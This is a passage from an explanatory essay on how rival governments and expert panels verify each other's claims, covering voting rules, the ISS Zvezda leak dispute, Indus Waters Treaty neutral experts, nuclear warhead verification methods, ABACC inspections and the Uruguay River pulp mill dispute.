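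Her colleagues can reason in the same way, which makes their signatures less informative and her doubts more important. The two effects balance when doubtful members sign about one time in three. The panel then approves 66 per cent of safe dams and 1.1 per cent of unsafe ones. If everyone voted honestly, it would approve only 0.006 per cent of unsafe dams. If only four votes are required, the panel approves 98 per cent of safe dams and 1.7 per cent of unsafe ones, and in this example members have no reason to vote against their own judgement. Unanimity therefore blocks a third of safe dams in return for a small reduction in false approvals. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that in large juries unanimity leads to more errors of both kinds than a less strict rule.

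Their result applies only partly to real panels. Peter Coughlan replied in the same journal in 2000 that unanimity performs well if jurors with similar aims can talk before they vote, and panel members talk for months. The result also depends on shared aims, and an expert who wants to stop the dam will not dismiss his own doubts. It applies better to the outside members and to any party expert who privately trusts the others' competence more than his own. A panel can keep these members from dismissing their doubts by having everyone write down their judgements before they see anyone else's.

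### The air leak on the space station

No voting rule can produce a joint finding if two equal delegations hold opposite views and neither gives way. This happened to the American and Russian experts who advise on the International Space Station, over an air leak in Zvezda, a module in the station's Russian segment. The leak began in September 2019 in a tunnel known as PrK, which leads to a docking port for cargo ships. CNN (2024) reported that the leak rate reached a new high that year.

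Russia is the host here because it operates the module, and its partners are exposed to the danger. But Russian cosmonauts live closest to the cracks, so Russia has more reason to take it seriously than a country whose dam would flood only its neighbours.

The Joint Commission reviewed the leak. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S.-Russian ISS Commission* describes it as a combination of Cabana's committee and the Advisory Expert Council of Roscosmos, the Russian space agency. It makes recommendations to both agencies, whose managers also hold their own regular meetings. When it met in Moscow in September 2024, its members could not agree on what was causing the cracks or how dangerous they were.

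The Russian side thought the most probable cause was fatigue, in which repeated tiny vibrations gradually crack the metal. NASA suspected several causes acting together, including air pressure, mechanical loads, stress already in the metal, the metal's properties and its surroundings. Engineers need to know the cause to predict how a crack will grow. Roscosmos did not think the tunnel could realistically break apart, but NASA feared a "catastrophic failure".

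Cabana made the disagreement public on 13 November 2024, at his committee's first open session since March 2020. He said the Russians believed continued operation was safe but "can't prove that to our satisfaction", and the Americans could not prove the opposite to the Russians. The two sides had no agreed rule about who had to prove what. The station could keep operating until both found it unsafe, so Russia's confidence was enough to keep it open. NASA's doubts would have closed it if operation had required both sides to find it safe. Those doubts evidently had limits, though, because NASA chose to keep its astronauts aboard.

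The commission recommended bringing in experts from universities or industry to find the cause of the cracks. Cabana said that "good engineers should be able to reach a solution and agree on it". By February 2025 both agencies had accepted the recommendation and planned a meeting in Moscow to exchange data, but SpacePolicyOnline reported little sign of progress. The outside experts had no vote to break the tie.

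Meanwhile the two agencies reduced the crew's exposure without agreeing on the risk. SpaceNews reported that the crew normally keeps the tunnel sealed off from the rest of the station. Whenever cosmonauts open it to reach a cargo ship, the crew closes the hatch between the Russian and American segments, with each side's crew in its own segment. If the tunnel then failed, the American segment would keep its air. The astronaut Mike Barratt called this "not a comfortable thing" but the best agreement the experts on both sides could reach. Aviation Week's *Space Ops* describes two further precautions, patching the known cracks and pressurising the tunnel less often to limit stress on the metal.

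The repairs repeatedly seemed to have worked. Roscosmos announced in June 2025 that the leak had stopped completely, but its deputy head, Sergei Krikalev, said a month later that longer observation showed air still escaping, according to Gazeta.ru's *На МКС произошла утечка* (2026). In March 2026 a senior NASA official told Congress there were no more leaks. Cabana was more cautious at the end of April, saying the cause was still under investigation, according to ISS Tracker's *ISS module cracking still unresolved despite stopping air leaks*. The two sides had moved closer on the cause and agreed on a list of further tests, but still disagreed about how bad the consequences could be.

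The leak returned within weeks. On 5 June 2026 NASA ordered five of the seven people aboard into a docked SpaceX capsule that was ready to leave. SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter Due to Russian Segment* explains that Roscosmos planned to cut a bracket to look for the source of the leak, and that NASA thought this could endanger the surrounding structure. Two cosmonauts stayed behind to do the work, while a third sheltered with the Americans and a European. Roscosmos then postponed the cutting to take more measurements, a decision NASA strongly supported, and used sealant instead. Gazeta.ru reported that the leak had doubled since 1 June, from one pound of air a day to two, but that Roscosmos saw no danger to the crew.

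The leak returned, so both agencies had declared success too early. NASA may still have been wrong about a catastrophic failure, because a growing leak can remain a slow one. The episode is better evidence of how the agencies handle disagreement. NASA did not need the commission's consent to move people into the capsule, and Roscosmos changed its plan the same day.

By the autumn, the agencies' public accounts of the tunnel's future were hard to reconcile. The Insider's *«Роскосмос» законсервирует переходную камеру на модуле «Звезда»* (2026) reported a claim by launch analyst Georgy Trishkin, who cited unnamed sources, that NASA had pressed Roscosmos into closing the tunnel. Roscosmos head Dmitry Bakanov said on 29 October that there were no plans to mothball the tunnel and that it was working as before.

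The next cargo ship's route fits the reports of a closure better than the denial. The space historian Anatoly Zak had written that the tunnel was permanently closed and that the ship would therefore have to dock twice (*Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda*). In late November the ship docked at a module other than Zvezda, although it was Zvezda's turn to receive a cargo ship, according to Kommersant's *Грузовой корабль «Прогресс МС-36» с «Теледроидом» пристыковался к МКС*. If the closure is permanent, the crew has the precaution NASA wanted, even though the commission never agreed on the danger that would justify it.

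### Neutral experts on the Indus

Under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, a single neutral expert can make binding decisions on certain technical disagreements between India and Pakistan, so the procedure cannot end in a tie. The treaty gives Pakistan most of the water of three western rivers but lets India build hydroelectric plants on them within design limits. The expert decides whether a design complies with the treaty, which is a narrower question than whether the dam is safe.

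The procedure's first test was the Baglihar dam, which India was building on the Chenab. Pakistan objected to the design, partly because gates low in the dam could give India control over the river's flow. The World Bank appointed a Swiss engineer, Raymond Lafitte, who ruled in February 2007. He allowed the gated spillway but required India to lower the top of the dam, reduce the water it could store for daily operation and raise the intakes. Both governments claimed success. A divided ruling is easier for each side to accept, and Lafitte did not need either government's engineers to sign it.

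The second case, which India itself started, concerns two more Indian plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)*, the World Bank appointed Michel Lino in October 2022 after consulting both governments, and representatives of both signed the terms of his employment. The court, based in The Hague, provides his secretariat. Lino spent nine days visiting the plants in June 2024, after his technical assistant and two engineers from each country had prepared the visit.

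Construction at Ratle continued while he worked. In early 2025 Pakistan asked him to seek a promise from India not to pour concrete to the crest of the spillway until 30 days after a second site visit. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026), he replied on 11 April that he had power over the conduct of the case but not over the construction of the dam. He also warned that India might finish the spillway and intakes before he gave his decision, and might then have to alter completed work.

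Later that month gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of supporting the terrorism behind the attack, which Pakistan denied. India also announced that it was holding the treaty "in abeyance", and in May it asked Lino to pause the case. He refused because this would have let one party decide when the proceedings stopped and resumed. India then withdrew. The neutral expert's process continued without India, although The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules* describes it as "discontinued". Lino held his next meeting in Vienna in November 2025, which Pakistan's team attended without India.

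He has tried to limit the damage from India's absence. He sends India the documents, invites its comments and has said it can return at any time. In December 2025 he refused Pakistan's request for an early ruling on parts of Ratle, because the design elements depend on one another and a hasty decision might miss something. His timetable also let both governments comment on a draft decision. But in November he had said that he would decide without a second round of written arguments or further site visits if India stayed away. India had also not sent the updated construction schedule he ordered, and its hydraulic model tests for the spillway were still pending in April 2025. By mid-2026 the case file included terms of reference for modelling specialists, who may provide some of the missing information.

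A separate Court of Arbitration, which Pakistan requested under the same treaty and India has never recognised, complicates matters further. According to Aceris Law, the World Bank regards the two proceedings as independent and says the treaty gives it no power to decide which comes first. The firm recommends that future treaties with both procedures specify which goes first and how each affects the other.

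On 31 August 2026 the court ruled that the treaty remained fully in force. Daily Sabah's *Int'l panel rules India to comply with water-sharing with Pakistan* reports the court's reasoning that even if India's allegations about terrorism were true, they would not amount to a material breach of a treaty that deals with water. The court also prohibited India from concreting Ratle's wall and intake above certain levels until 90 days after Lino's decision, which it expected in July 2027. Lino had said he could not impose such a ban himself. *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan* (Latif, 2026) quotes India's foreign ministry as replying that the court's pronouncements "will have no effect on India's actions".

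### When one side loses

The arrangements differ most in what a party can do when the evidence or the other members go against it.

| Arrangement | What the losing side can do | What the other side gets |
|---|---|---|
| Two delegations that must agree, as on the space station | Withhold its agreement | No joint finding, and whatever precautions it can take or negotiate |
| A panel that signs one text, as on the Nile | Hold out for softer wording | A text that both sides can quote selectively |
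| A majority vote with printed dissent, as under the Espoo rules | Publish its objections | A finding, together with the case against it |
| A neutral expert with binding authority, as on the Indus | Stop taking part, or refuse to comply | A legal ruling, possibly on incomplete evidence |

For a dispute between two hostile governments, a majority vote with printed dissent seems the best of these methods for establishing facts. The panel can reach a finding that one side dislikes, and readers can check the dissenting expert's argument in the report. This method still needs an outside member whom both sides will tolerate. An expert whose decision is binding is more useful when the parties need one answer so that building can go ahead, as at Baglihar. But his authority does not guarantee the host's cooperation, and without it he may lack the measurements he needs.

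Deadlock or delay also usually helps the host, because the system keeps running or construction continues. NASA could protect its astronauts by closing a hatch, but Pakistan will have no similar protection once the wall at Ratle is finished. It therefore sought limits on the concrete work before the neutral expert had decided anything about the design.

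## How rivals inspect what the host keeps secret

Egypt would have learned about a dam's foundation from the rock studies that Ethiopia reportedly withheld from the Nile panel. A rival that fully measured a nuclear warhead would learn how the weapon works and perhaps how to defend against it. A country therefore has a strong reason to refuse inspection even if it has kept every promise about its warheads.

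If two nuclear-armed rivals agree to dismantle some of their warheads, the inspector needs to know that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead. Otherwise, the host could dismantle dummies and hide its real weapons. The host needs to know that the inspection will reveal nothing else. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) requires such a test to accept genuine warheads, reject fakes and leak no secrets. According to the same paper, fear of leaks had kept these tests out of practical use for more than fifty years.

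### Inside an information barrier

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. It concerned plutonium that the two countries no longer wanted for weapons and might place under the agency's permanent monitoring. Some of it still had secret shapes and compositions, which neither country could show to the agency's inspectors because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire nuclear weapons.

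The experts' solution was an information barrier, equipment that measures a secret object but shows the inspector only a yes or a no. They called their design the AVNG. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) describe it in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*. It works in five steps:

1. The host's staff place a sealed container in a shielded chamber.
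2. One detector records the energies of the gamma rays that come out, which reveal the types of plutonium inside. Another counts neutrons.
3. Computers in a shielded cabinet calculate the composition and mass. They have no hard drives, and they hold the secret data only in memory that goes blank when the power stops.
4. The computers compare the results with agreed thresholds.
5. A panel outside shows a green or red light for each of three questions. Does the container hold plutonium? Is there less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, as in weapons? Is there more plutonium than an agreed minimum?

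The mass calculation needs both detectors. The neutrons come mainly from plutonium-240, whose nuclei split spontaneously, and the gamma rays show what share of the plutonium is plutonium-240. If the neutron count indicates 231 grams of plutonium-240, and that is 6.6 per cent of the total, the container holds 3.5 kilograms of plutonium (231 ÷ 0.066). The inspector sees only that the mass exceeds the minimum.

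The machine also has an open mode, in which inspectors can see all the data from an unclassified test object. In secure mode, if anyone opens a door, a separate device cuts the power, which erases the data.

This secrecy makes the equipment hard to maintain. American engineers demonstrated two prototypes, in 1999 and 2000. Both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the machines gave no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues report that tracing the faults took a lot of time.

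### Attributes and templates

The AVNG checks attributes, which are general properties the parties agree on in advance. Any container with enough weapons-grade plutonium would pass, whether or not the plutonium had ever been part of a warhead. The parties accepted this limitation. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the programme, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that they considered verifying actual warheads but expected far greater security problems. More specific attributes would not necessarily help. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that attributes chosen to describe real warheads may themselves be secret.

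A template test instead compares the object with one that both sides accept as genuine. To pass, a fake has to match the original in everything the test measures, and nobody has to disclose what the original is like. But if the original is a fake, every copy of it will pass. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) suggests letting the inspector pick the reference warhead from weapons on active duty. A host would take a serious military risk by putting dummies in its own missiles.

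### Who had the equipment last

An inspector who sees only a light has to trust the machine that controls it. Authentication is the inspector's check that the machine reports accurately. The host separately checks that the machine does not store or transmit secrets and is safe to use near a weapon. Specialists call this check "certification", which is different from certifying that a dam or reactor meets a safety standard.

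Each side can use its own check of the inspection equipment to tamper with it. A slide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, summarizes the problem as "Who gets it last?" *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021), a history of the Trilateral Initiative, explains that if the IAEA supplied the equipment, the United States and Russia would examine it by secret methods, and the agency would then have to make sure that they had not altered it. A country that rejected the equipment might not explain why or even give it back. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) adds that the host may examine the equipment without the inspector present. If the inspector has it last, the host has to worry that the inspector has hidden a transmitter in it.

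The host usually supplies the equipment, even when both sides designed it. Luke (2010) explains in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* that the host's nuclear sites have their own safety and security rules, which any machine used there must meet.

The inspector's main worry is then a hidden switch, which could let a dishonest machine measure correctly while inspectors tested it in open mode, then show green for everything in secure mode. PNNL, another American government laboratory, therefore includes a search for hidden switches in its account of authentication. The AVNG's designers also made such a switch harder to build by using one computer to make the measurements and another to control the machine, as Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features*. Only the control computer receives the signal that a container is secret, and it cannot send information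 to the measurement computer, which therefore performs the same calculation in both modes. An inspector would still have to check that the link runs only one way and that nothing changes the result before it reaches the lights.

### Taking devices apart at random

Random selection lets the inspector examine equipment in private without giving him a chance to tamper with the device that will measure the warhead. Suppose the host builds ten identical devices. The inspector chooses three and takes them apart, and nobody uses them again. The parties then pick one of the other seven at random to measure the warhead.

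If the host has altered k of the ten devices, the chance that the inspector finds at least one is:

1 − C(10 − k, 3) ÷ C(10, 3)

Here C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three things from n. There are 120 ways to choose three devices from ten. If the host altered five, only 10 choices avoid them all, so the inspector finds at least one 92 per cent of the time. If the host altered one, 84 choices avoid it, so the inspector finds it 30 per cent of the time.

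A host that alters only one device is hard to catch, but it succeeds only if the parties also pick that device for the measurement. The altered device escapes inspection 70 per cent of the time, and the parties then pick it one time in seven, so the host succeeds 10 per cent of the time.

| Devices altered | Inspector finds at least one | An altered device makes the measurement undetected |
|---|---|---|
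| 1 | 30% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 53% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 92% | 6.0% |

The host does best by altering two devices. Even then it succeeds less than one time in seven, and the inspector catches it more than half the time.

These figures assume that the inspector recognises an altered device when he takes it apart. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) warns that nobody can yet fully inspect modern digital chips, whose parts are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. If the inspector recognised an alteration only half the time, his chance of catching a host that altered five devices would fall from 92 to 59 per cent, and for a host that altered one device it would fall from 30 to 15 per cent. He also has to watch the remaining devices until the measurement, or the host could swap them. The Los Alamos slides call random selection complex and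 expensive and recommend using it only when necessary.

### What the Trilateral Initiative achieved

The working group was too optimistic when it reported in 2002 that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from verifying the plutonium. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, records that Shea himself listed authentication among the unresolved issues. According to Mayhew, the parties had agreed to design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together, but the programme ended before they did. They also had not settled the cost, which one unofficial estimate put at $10 million a year, or the conditions under which plutonium would count as permanently unusable for weapons.

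The inspections would also have required many measurements. Shea writes that the working group chose its sample sizes on the assumption that a host secretly taking back about 1 per cent of the monitored stock might be preparing a strategic change. In a very large store where one container in a hundred is false, an inspector has to measure about 300 at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

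The programme ended mainly for political reasons. Shea blames the new Bush and Putin administrations, which had less interest in it than their predecessors. Neither country went on to negotiate an agreement with the agency to put the system into use.

Scientists from the two countries kept working on the AVNG. A Russian nuclear weapons institute in Sarov built the machine with American money and demonstrated it over three days in June 2009. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues describe the tests in *AVNG System Demonstration*. The American observers could not enter the secure area, so they sat in a conference room with a telephone and each afternoon watched a video of that morning's measurements.

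The observers found simple ways to check that the video was genuine. Each morning they gave the Russians an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. They also phoned in requests to "smile and wave at the camera", and once they chose which plutonium source the operators would measure next.

The machine gave the correct lights every time. A source with 3.5 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium produced three green lights. One-kilogram sources failed the mass test because the threshold was 2 kilograms, and one also failed the composition test. The operators also tried an imitation that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. When they filled in a groove on one container to mark it as secret, the machine switched to secure mode. When they opened a door in that mode, the machine shut down.

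The demonstration showed that the design worked, but the plutonium sources it used were easy to classify. The Russians had also made a 2-kilogram source with a plutonium-240 ratio of 0.10, right at both thresholds, but Kondratov and colleagues do not report measuring it. The demonstration also did not test the design against a cheating host. The sources had Russian certificates, although American experts had checked the measurement data behind them and the observers saw the Russians check the seals on the containers. Thron and colleagues concede that authentication generally cannot give absolute confidence. Mayhew adds that the IAEA would still have had to authenticate the machine for itself.

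### Practising with an imaginary warhead

Britain and Norway ran their own exercises, which Hoibraten (2011) describes as the first collaboration of this kind between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed host and Britain an inspector from a country without such weapons. According to the UK government, the teams met in December 2008 to negotiate the inspection and visit the site. In June 2009 the British team inspected the dismantling of one imaginary warhead at a mock weapons facility in Norway. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reports that this visit was also the first field test of its information barrier, for which the two countries had jointly designed two prototypes.

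Swapping roles let the teams make mistakes safely, since Norway, as host, had no warhead secrets to lose. It also let British officials experience a host's restrictions as inspectors. But a host with no secrets to protect may be more relaxed than one guarding a real weapon.

Even allies can find it hard to keep trusting one another as hosts and monitors. The United States and Britain ran a similar exercise in 2010 and 2011, with participants playing these roles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, summarising a review by Los Alamos scientists, reports that the players' confidence in the process was easily disrupted.

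### A test that never records the secret

An information barrier collects secret data and then has to protect it. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, which proposes a way to verify warheads without collecting that data. A zero-knowledge proof is a method from cryptography that convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

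The test sends a beam of neutrons through the object to a row of detectors. Each detector is a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets of overheated liquid. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, and the bubbles remain, so the tube keeps a running total. A bubble count from empty tubes would reveal which parts of the warhead block the most neutrons. To prevent that, the host privately preloads each tube with enough bubbles to bring a genuine warhead's count up to an agreed total:

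preload + bubbles from a genuine warhead = agreed total

Suppose the agreed total is 1,200. If a genuine warhead would produce 400 bubbles in one tube and 900 in another, the host preloads 800 and 300. Both tubes then finish at about 1,200, which the inspector could have predicted without any warhead. If a fake lets more neutrons through and produces 600 bubbles in the first tube, that tube finishes at 1,400, and the inspector sees that something is wrong.

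Bubble counts vary by chance, and a pattern in that variation could reveal secrets. The preloaded bubbles and those the warhead adds both follow the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events. The sum of two such counts is also Poisson, and its spread depends only on the total. Every tube's count therefore varies by about 35 bubbles either way (√1,200), whatever is in front of it.

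A dishonest host could preload the tubes to match a fake. The inspector therefore decides at random which set of tubes to use with the trusted reference warhead and which with the object under test. If the host has prepared a different set for each, the inspector has an even chance of swapping them and exposing the fake. After five rounds the host has a 3 per cent chance of escaping detection (0.5⁵), provided the count reliably reveals a mismatch. Cheating also endangers the host's secrets, because the count from a mismatched set reveals features of the objects.

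Philippe and colleagues tested the idea at a Princeton laboratory, with a pattern of steel and aluminium cubes in place of a warhead. They used seven tubes and summed ten exposures to reach a total of 1,191 bubbles. They scored each object by adding up its deviations across the tubes:

T = Σ (N − Nₘₐₓ)² ÷ (2Nₘₐₓ + Nᵣₑf)

N is the final count in a tube, Nₘₐₓ is the agreed total, and Nᵣₑf is the number of bubbles the genuine object produces in that tube. The divisor is the variation expected from chance, including errors in calibration and in measuring the genuine object. With seven tubes, a genuine object should score about 7.

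| Object | Score (T) | Chance that a genuine object would score this high |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine pattern | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | 453 | Almost zero |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Almost zero |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | Almost zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The last fake would pass if the parties rejected only objects with scores that a genuine object would get less than 1 per cent of the time. A 5 per cent limit would catch it but would also reject one genuine object in twenty. More measurements would help to separate fakes from genuine objects. The trial used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it supports the principle more than its use on a real weapon.

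A later paper, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography*, reports that a related method accepted honest copies of a highly enriched uranium object and rejected a fake made of depleted uranium. The method uses analogue circuits, which are easier to inspect than digital chips, but it still needs authentication. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, argues that authentication must cover the whole system, because the inspector must also know that a relevant measurement took place.

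### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina were long-standing rivals when they set up a joint nuclear inspection agency, ABACC, in July 1991. It checks that neither country diverts nuclear material to forbidden uses. Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine facilities and Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones, which ABACC says keeps the results impartial. The inspectors collect equipment and seals from the agency, inspect the facility with its operator present, then return the equipment and write a report. The IAEA takes part in the inspections. Kassenova (2017), in *Nuclear Safeguards in Brazil and Argentina*, counted 76 facilities under the system.

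The French–Spanish agreement of 1866 also let each country's engineers visit the other's works, but it did not create a common institution for them to report to. ABACC is such an institution, and its equipment belongs to neither country alone.

Each government probably accepted the system partly because it gained the same access it gave. An inspector who made unreasonable demands could expect the other country's inspectors to do the same. The two governments also kept their own nuclear authorities. A speaker in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Designing and Implementing Bilateral Inspections in Argentina and Brazil* contrasts this with Euratom, the European system, which deals directly with nuclear plant operators, and says the extra layer is complicated, "but it works".

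Good relations between the countries helped too. In interviews with the news agency IPS, the Argentine professor Federico Merke said that inspections generate a lot of trust, while another interviewee said that ABACC works well because the two countries have no conflicts. Both explanations are plausible, since trust and successful inspections could reinforce each other. ABACC's record is therefore weak evidence that countries with worse relations, such as India and Pakistan, could run such a system now. ABACC was still training new inspectors in October 2026.

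### What these methods leave out

All these methods establish what an object is or how much material there is, but they do not show that a complicated system is safe. A green light can confirm that a container holds more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, but not that the container would survive a fire. ABACC's inspectors could account for all the fuel at a reactor without learning whether its cooling pumps would work after an earthquake.

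Adding more thresholds would not solve the problem, because the parties must choose the questions before they build the equipment. Luke considers a narrow, well-defined problem essential to joint design, and the AVNG's builders had one. Safety experts, however, often discover what to ask only after seeing the data. On the Nile, the panel and the contractor disagreed about which value to use for the rock's strength. An information barrier could have confirmed that the strength exceeded an agreed value, but settling the dispute required the test results and an understanding of how the rock would behave over time.

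Another weakness of a template test is that a copy of an unsafe object is also unsafe. The test could still be useful after a panel has examined one system in full. The host could then show that a second reactor pump, or the AI model it has deployed, is identical to the one the panel examined, without revealing its secrets to the experts again.

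## When a confidential report undermines trust

An information barrier protects the host's secrets during an inspection, but the parties still have to decide who else may read the experts' report. On the Nile, the three governments kept the panel's report confidential, and Ethiopia and Egypt gave the public conflicting accounts of it until a copy leaked.

A panel produces raw data, deliberations, dissents and conclusions. A government may have good reason to hide some of these but not others, so making the whole report confidential usually hides too much.

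### Data, debate and dissent

Publishing raw data can be dangerous. A survey that helps an engineer repair a dam's weakest section could also show a saboteur where to put explosives. A factory's records might show a competitor how it makes its product.

A panel that promises secrecy can also obtain evidence it would not otherwise get. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, writing in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2019, studied governments that have intelligence about another country's nuclear activities but fear that sharing it will expose how they collected it. They found that governments shared more with the IAEA after it improved its protection of such intelligence, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The fall may have had other causes, since the agency also gained wider inspection powers in the 1990s. Carnegie and Carson add that the arrangement gives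 well-informed governments a subtle influence over the agency.

Members also need some privacy to change their minds. David Stasavage argued in *International Organization* in 2004 that negotiators who bargain in public take overly aggressive positions to show their loyalty to the people they represent, which makes a breakdown more likely. Privacy lets them compromise, but the people they represent then find it harder to judge whether they did their job. A government's expert on a safety panel is in much the same position. He helps the panel if he admits in private that the other side's calculation is right, but a newspaper at home may call him a traitor if he says so in public.

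Evidence from real meetings supports part of this argument. In 1993 members of the committee that sets American interest rates learned that their staff had kept transcripts of past meetings, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage reported in *The Economic Journal* in 2008 that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman, despite the five-year delay. In a laboratory experiment published in 2018, Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes found that openness made committees worse at pooling what their members knew, because members wanted to look competent.

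Unlike central bankers and laboratory volunteers, a joint panel's members answer to rival governments, so openness might push them towards their governments' positions instead of the chairman's. Either way, they would stop saying what they think, so a panel should keep its discussions private.

A written dissent needs less protection than a remark in a meeting, because its author has chosen the words and decided to stand by them. But an expert who sides with the rival country may still lose his job if he is named, and with only two members per country, leaving out names does little to hide who wrote the dissent.

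But a report that hides who agreed leaves out the panel's best evidence that the dam is safe, which is the rival's approval. The host's approval is far weaker evidence, and a reader who learns only that "a majority" found the dam safe cannot tell whether the rival agreed. Fixed terms that a government cannot cut short would protect members better than anonymity, and readers would still know who agreed.

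The case for hiding conclusions is much weaker. Saying whether a dam meets a standard rarely helps a saboteur or a competitor. People living below an unsafe dam need to know about it, even if governments fear that bad news will cause panic. A short delay would give governments time to prepare.

### Why outsiders discount a secret conclusion

Suppose the host may describe a report that outsiders cannot read. Before the host speaks, an outsider puts the chance that the report is favourable at 50 per cent. The host would announce a favourable report whenever it got one, and would make the same announcement nine times in ten when it did not. After the announcement, the chance that the report is favourable is:

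0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.53

The announcement has shifted the outsider's estimate by only three percentage points. This also hurts an honest host with an excellent report, because the outsider can't distinguish it from a dishonest host with a bad report.

If the host may publish the report itself, outsiders should be able to infer a lot from its silence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why in separate articles in 1981. Suppose a report grades a dam from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each grade equally likely. If no host ever published, outsiders would assume the average grade, 3, so a host with a 4 or a 5 would publish. The silent hosts would then have grades of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a host with a 3 would publish too. The average for silent hosts would fall to 1.5, and a host with a 2 would publish. Outsiders could then conclude that any host still silent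 had a 1.

This reasoning holds only if outsiders know the report exists, the host cannot alter it, and the host alone decides whether to publish it. Joint panels often do not meet the last condition because both parties must consent to publication.

Suppose the host agrees to publish every favourable report and one unfavourable report in ten, while the exposed party agrees to publish every unfavourable report and one favourable report in ten. If both must agree, they publish one in ten reports of each kind. Silence is then equally likely after a good report and a bad one, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the outsider's estimate stays at 50 per cent. If the host alone had decided, the outsider would know from silence that the report was unfavourable.

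Each party can also blame the other for the silence, and outsiders cannot tell who is lying. The parties could solve this by each giving an outside member a binding written answer, at the same time, on whether to publish the report. The outside member would then publish both answers. A host with an unfavourable report could not safely pretend to favour publication, because the exposed party would also agree and the report would come out, so outsiders could again learn something from a refusal.

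### The pulp mill on the Uruguay River

Argentina and Uruguay argued for years over results that both governments already had. The dispute concerned a large pulp mill that the Finnish company Botnia opened in 2007 at Fray Bentos, on the Uruguayan bank of the river between the two countries. Argentine protesters blocked a bridge across the river for years. In 2010, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had failed to notify and consult Argentina properly, but it did not find that the mill had caused unlawful pollution.

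Under their *Agreement by exchange of notes* (2010), Argentina and Uruguay then set up a joint panel inside CARU, the commission through which they manage the river. Each country nominated two scientists. Uruguay's environmental agency would take duplicate samples at the mill and give one set to the panel, which could enter the mill up to 12 times a year. The main purpose was to give early warning if the mill broke the rules.

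The agreement required that the information "shall be made public" and allowed time for the scientific work, but it set no deadline and did not specify who would publish the results. MercoPress (2010), a news agency in Montevideo, reported a timetable of 60 days for a plan and another 90 days for a first full report. The committee made its first monitoring visit only in June 2011, and the two countries published no joint results until November 2016.

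Politicians described the results before they were published. In February 2012 Uruguay's foreign minister, Luis Almagro, told parliament that the joint results "will say the obvious", that the mill did not pollute. According to MercoPress' *It is official* (2012), Argentina had vetoed the release of four laboratory reports because it disagreed with the method for judging the temperature of the mill's waste water. The article took Uruguay's side, but it also mentioned that a Uruguayan lawmaker had asked his own government for the reports in November and received no reply. El Cronista reported that a former Uruguayan president, Julio María Sanguinetti, also accused Argentina of forbidding publication and, in the same statement, told the public what the unpublished results showed.

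EcoAméricas (2012) reported in October that the governments had spent two months negotiating the release of the data, and that Argentina, for its part, had accused Uruguay of "permanently obstructing" the monitoring.

In October 2013 Uruguay allowed the mill to produce more pulp. A day later Argentina's foreign minister, Héctor Timerman, promised to release a report by the Argentine scientists, according to El Cronista. The Argentine Foreign Ministry (2013) posted the report on its website on 9 October. The committee's two Argentine members, Esteban Lyons and Mabel Tudino, wrote it. Notife's *La confirmación sobre Botnia* called the report the first official confirmation that the mill was polluting the river.

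Argentine officials also complained that the committee could never arrive unannounced. Uruguay's environmental agency notified the company of each visit, a process that took around ten days. The Argentines argued that this gave the company time to clean up the waste water before anyone sampled it. The complaint is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the company did so.

Uruguay replied that the joint monitoring showed "without ambiguity" that the mill did not pollute (Notife, *Uruguay propuso aumentar los controles a la ex Botnia*). On 16 October it rejected Argentina's ultimatum over the higher output and proposed stricter standards for both banks (MercoPress, *Pulp mill dispute*, 2013). After Timerman publicised the presence of the insecticide endosulfan near the mill, Uruguay's president, José Mujica, answered that the Argentine side had ten times more of it, El Cronista reported.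 Each man had picked a measurement that suited his side, and outsiders could not tell whether either was typical.

### What the joint report settled

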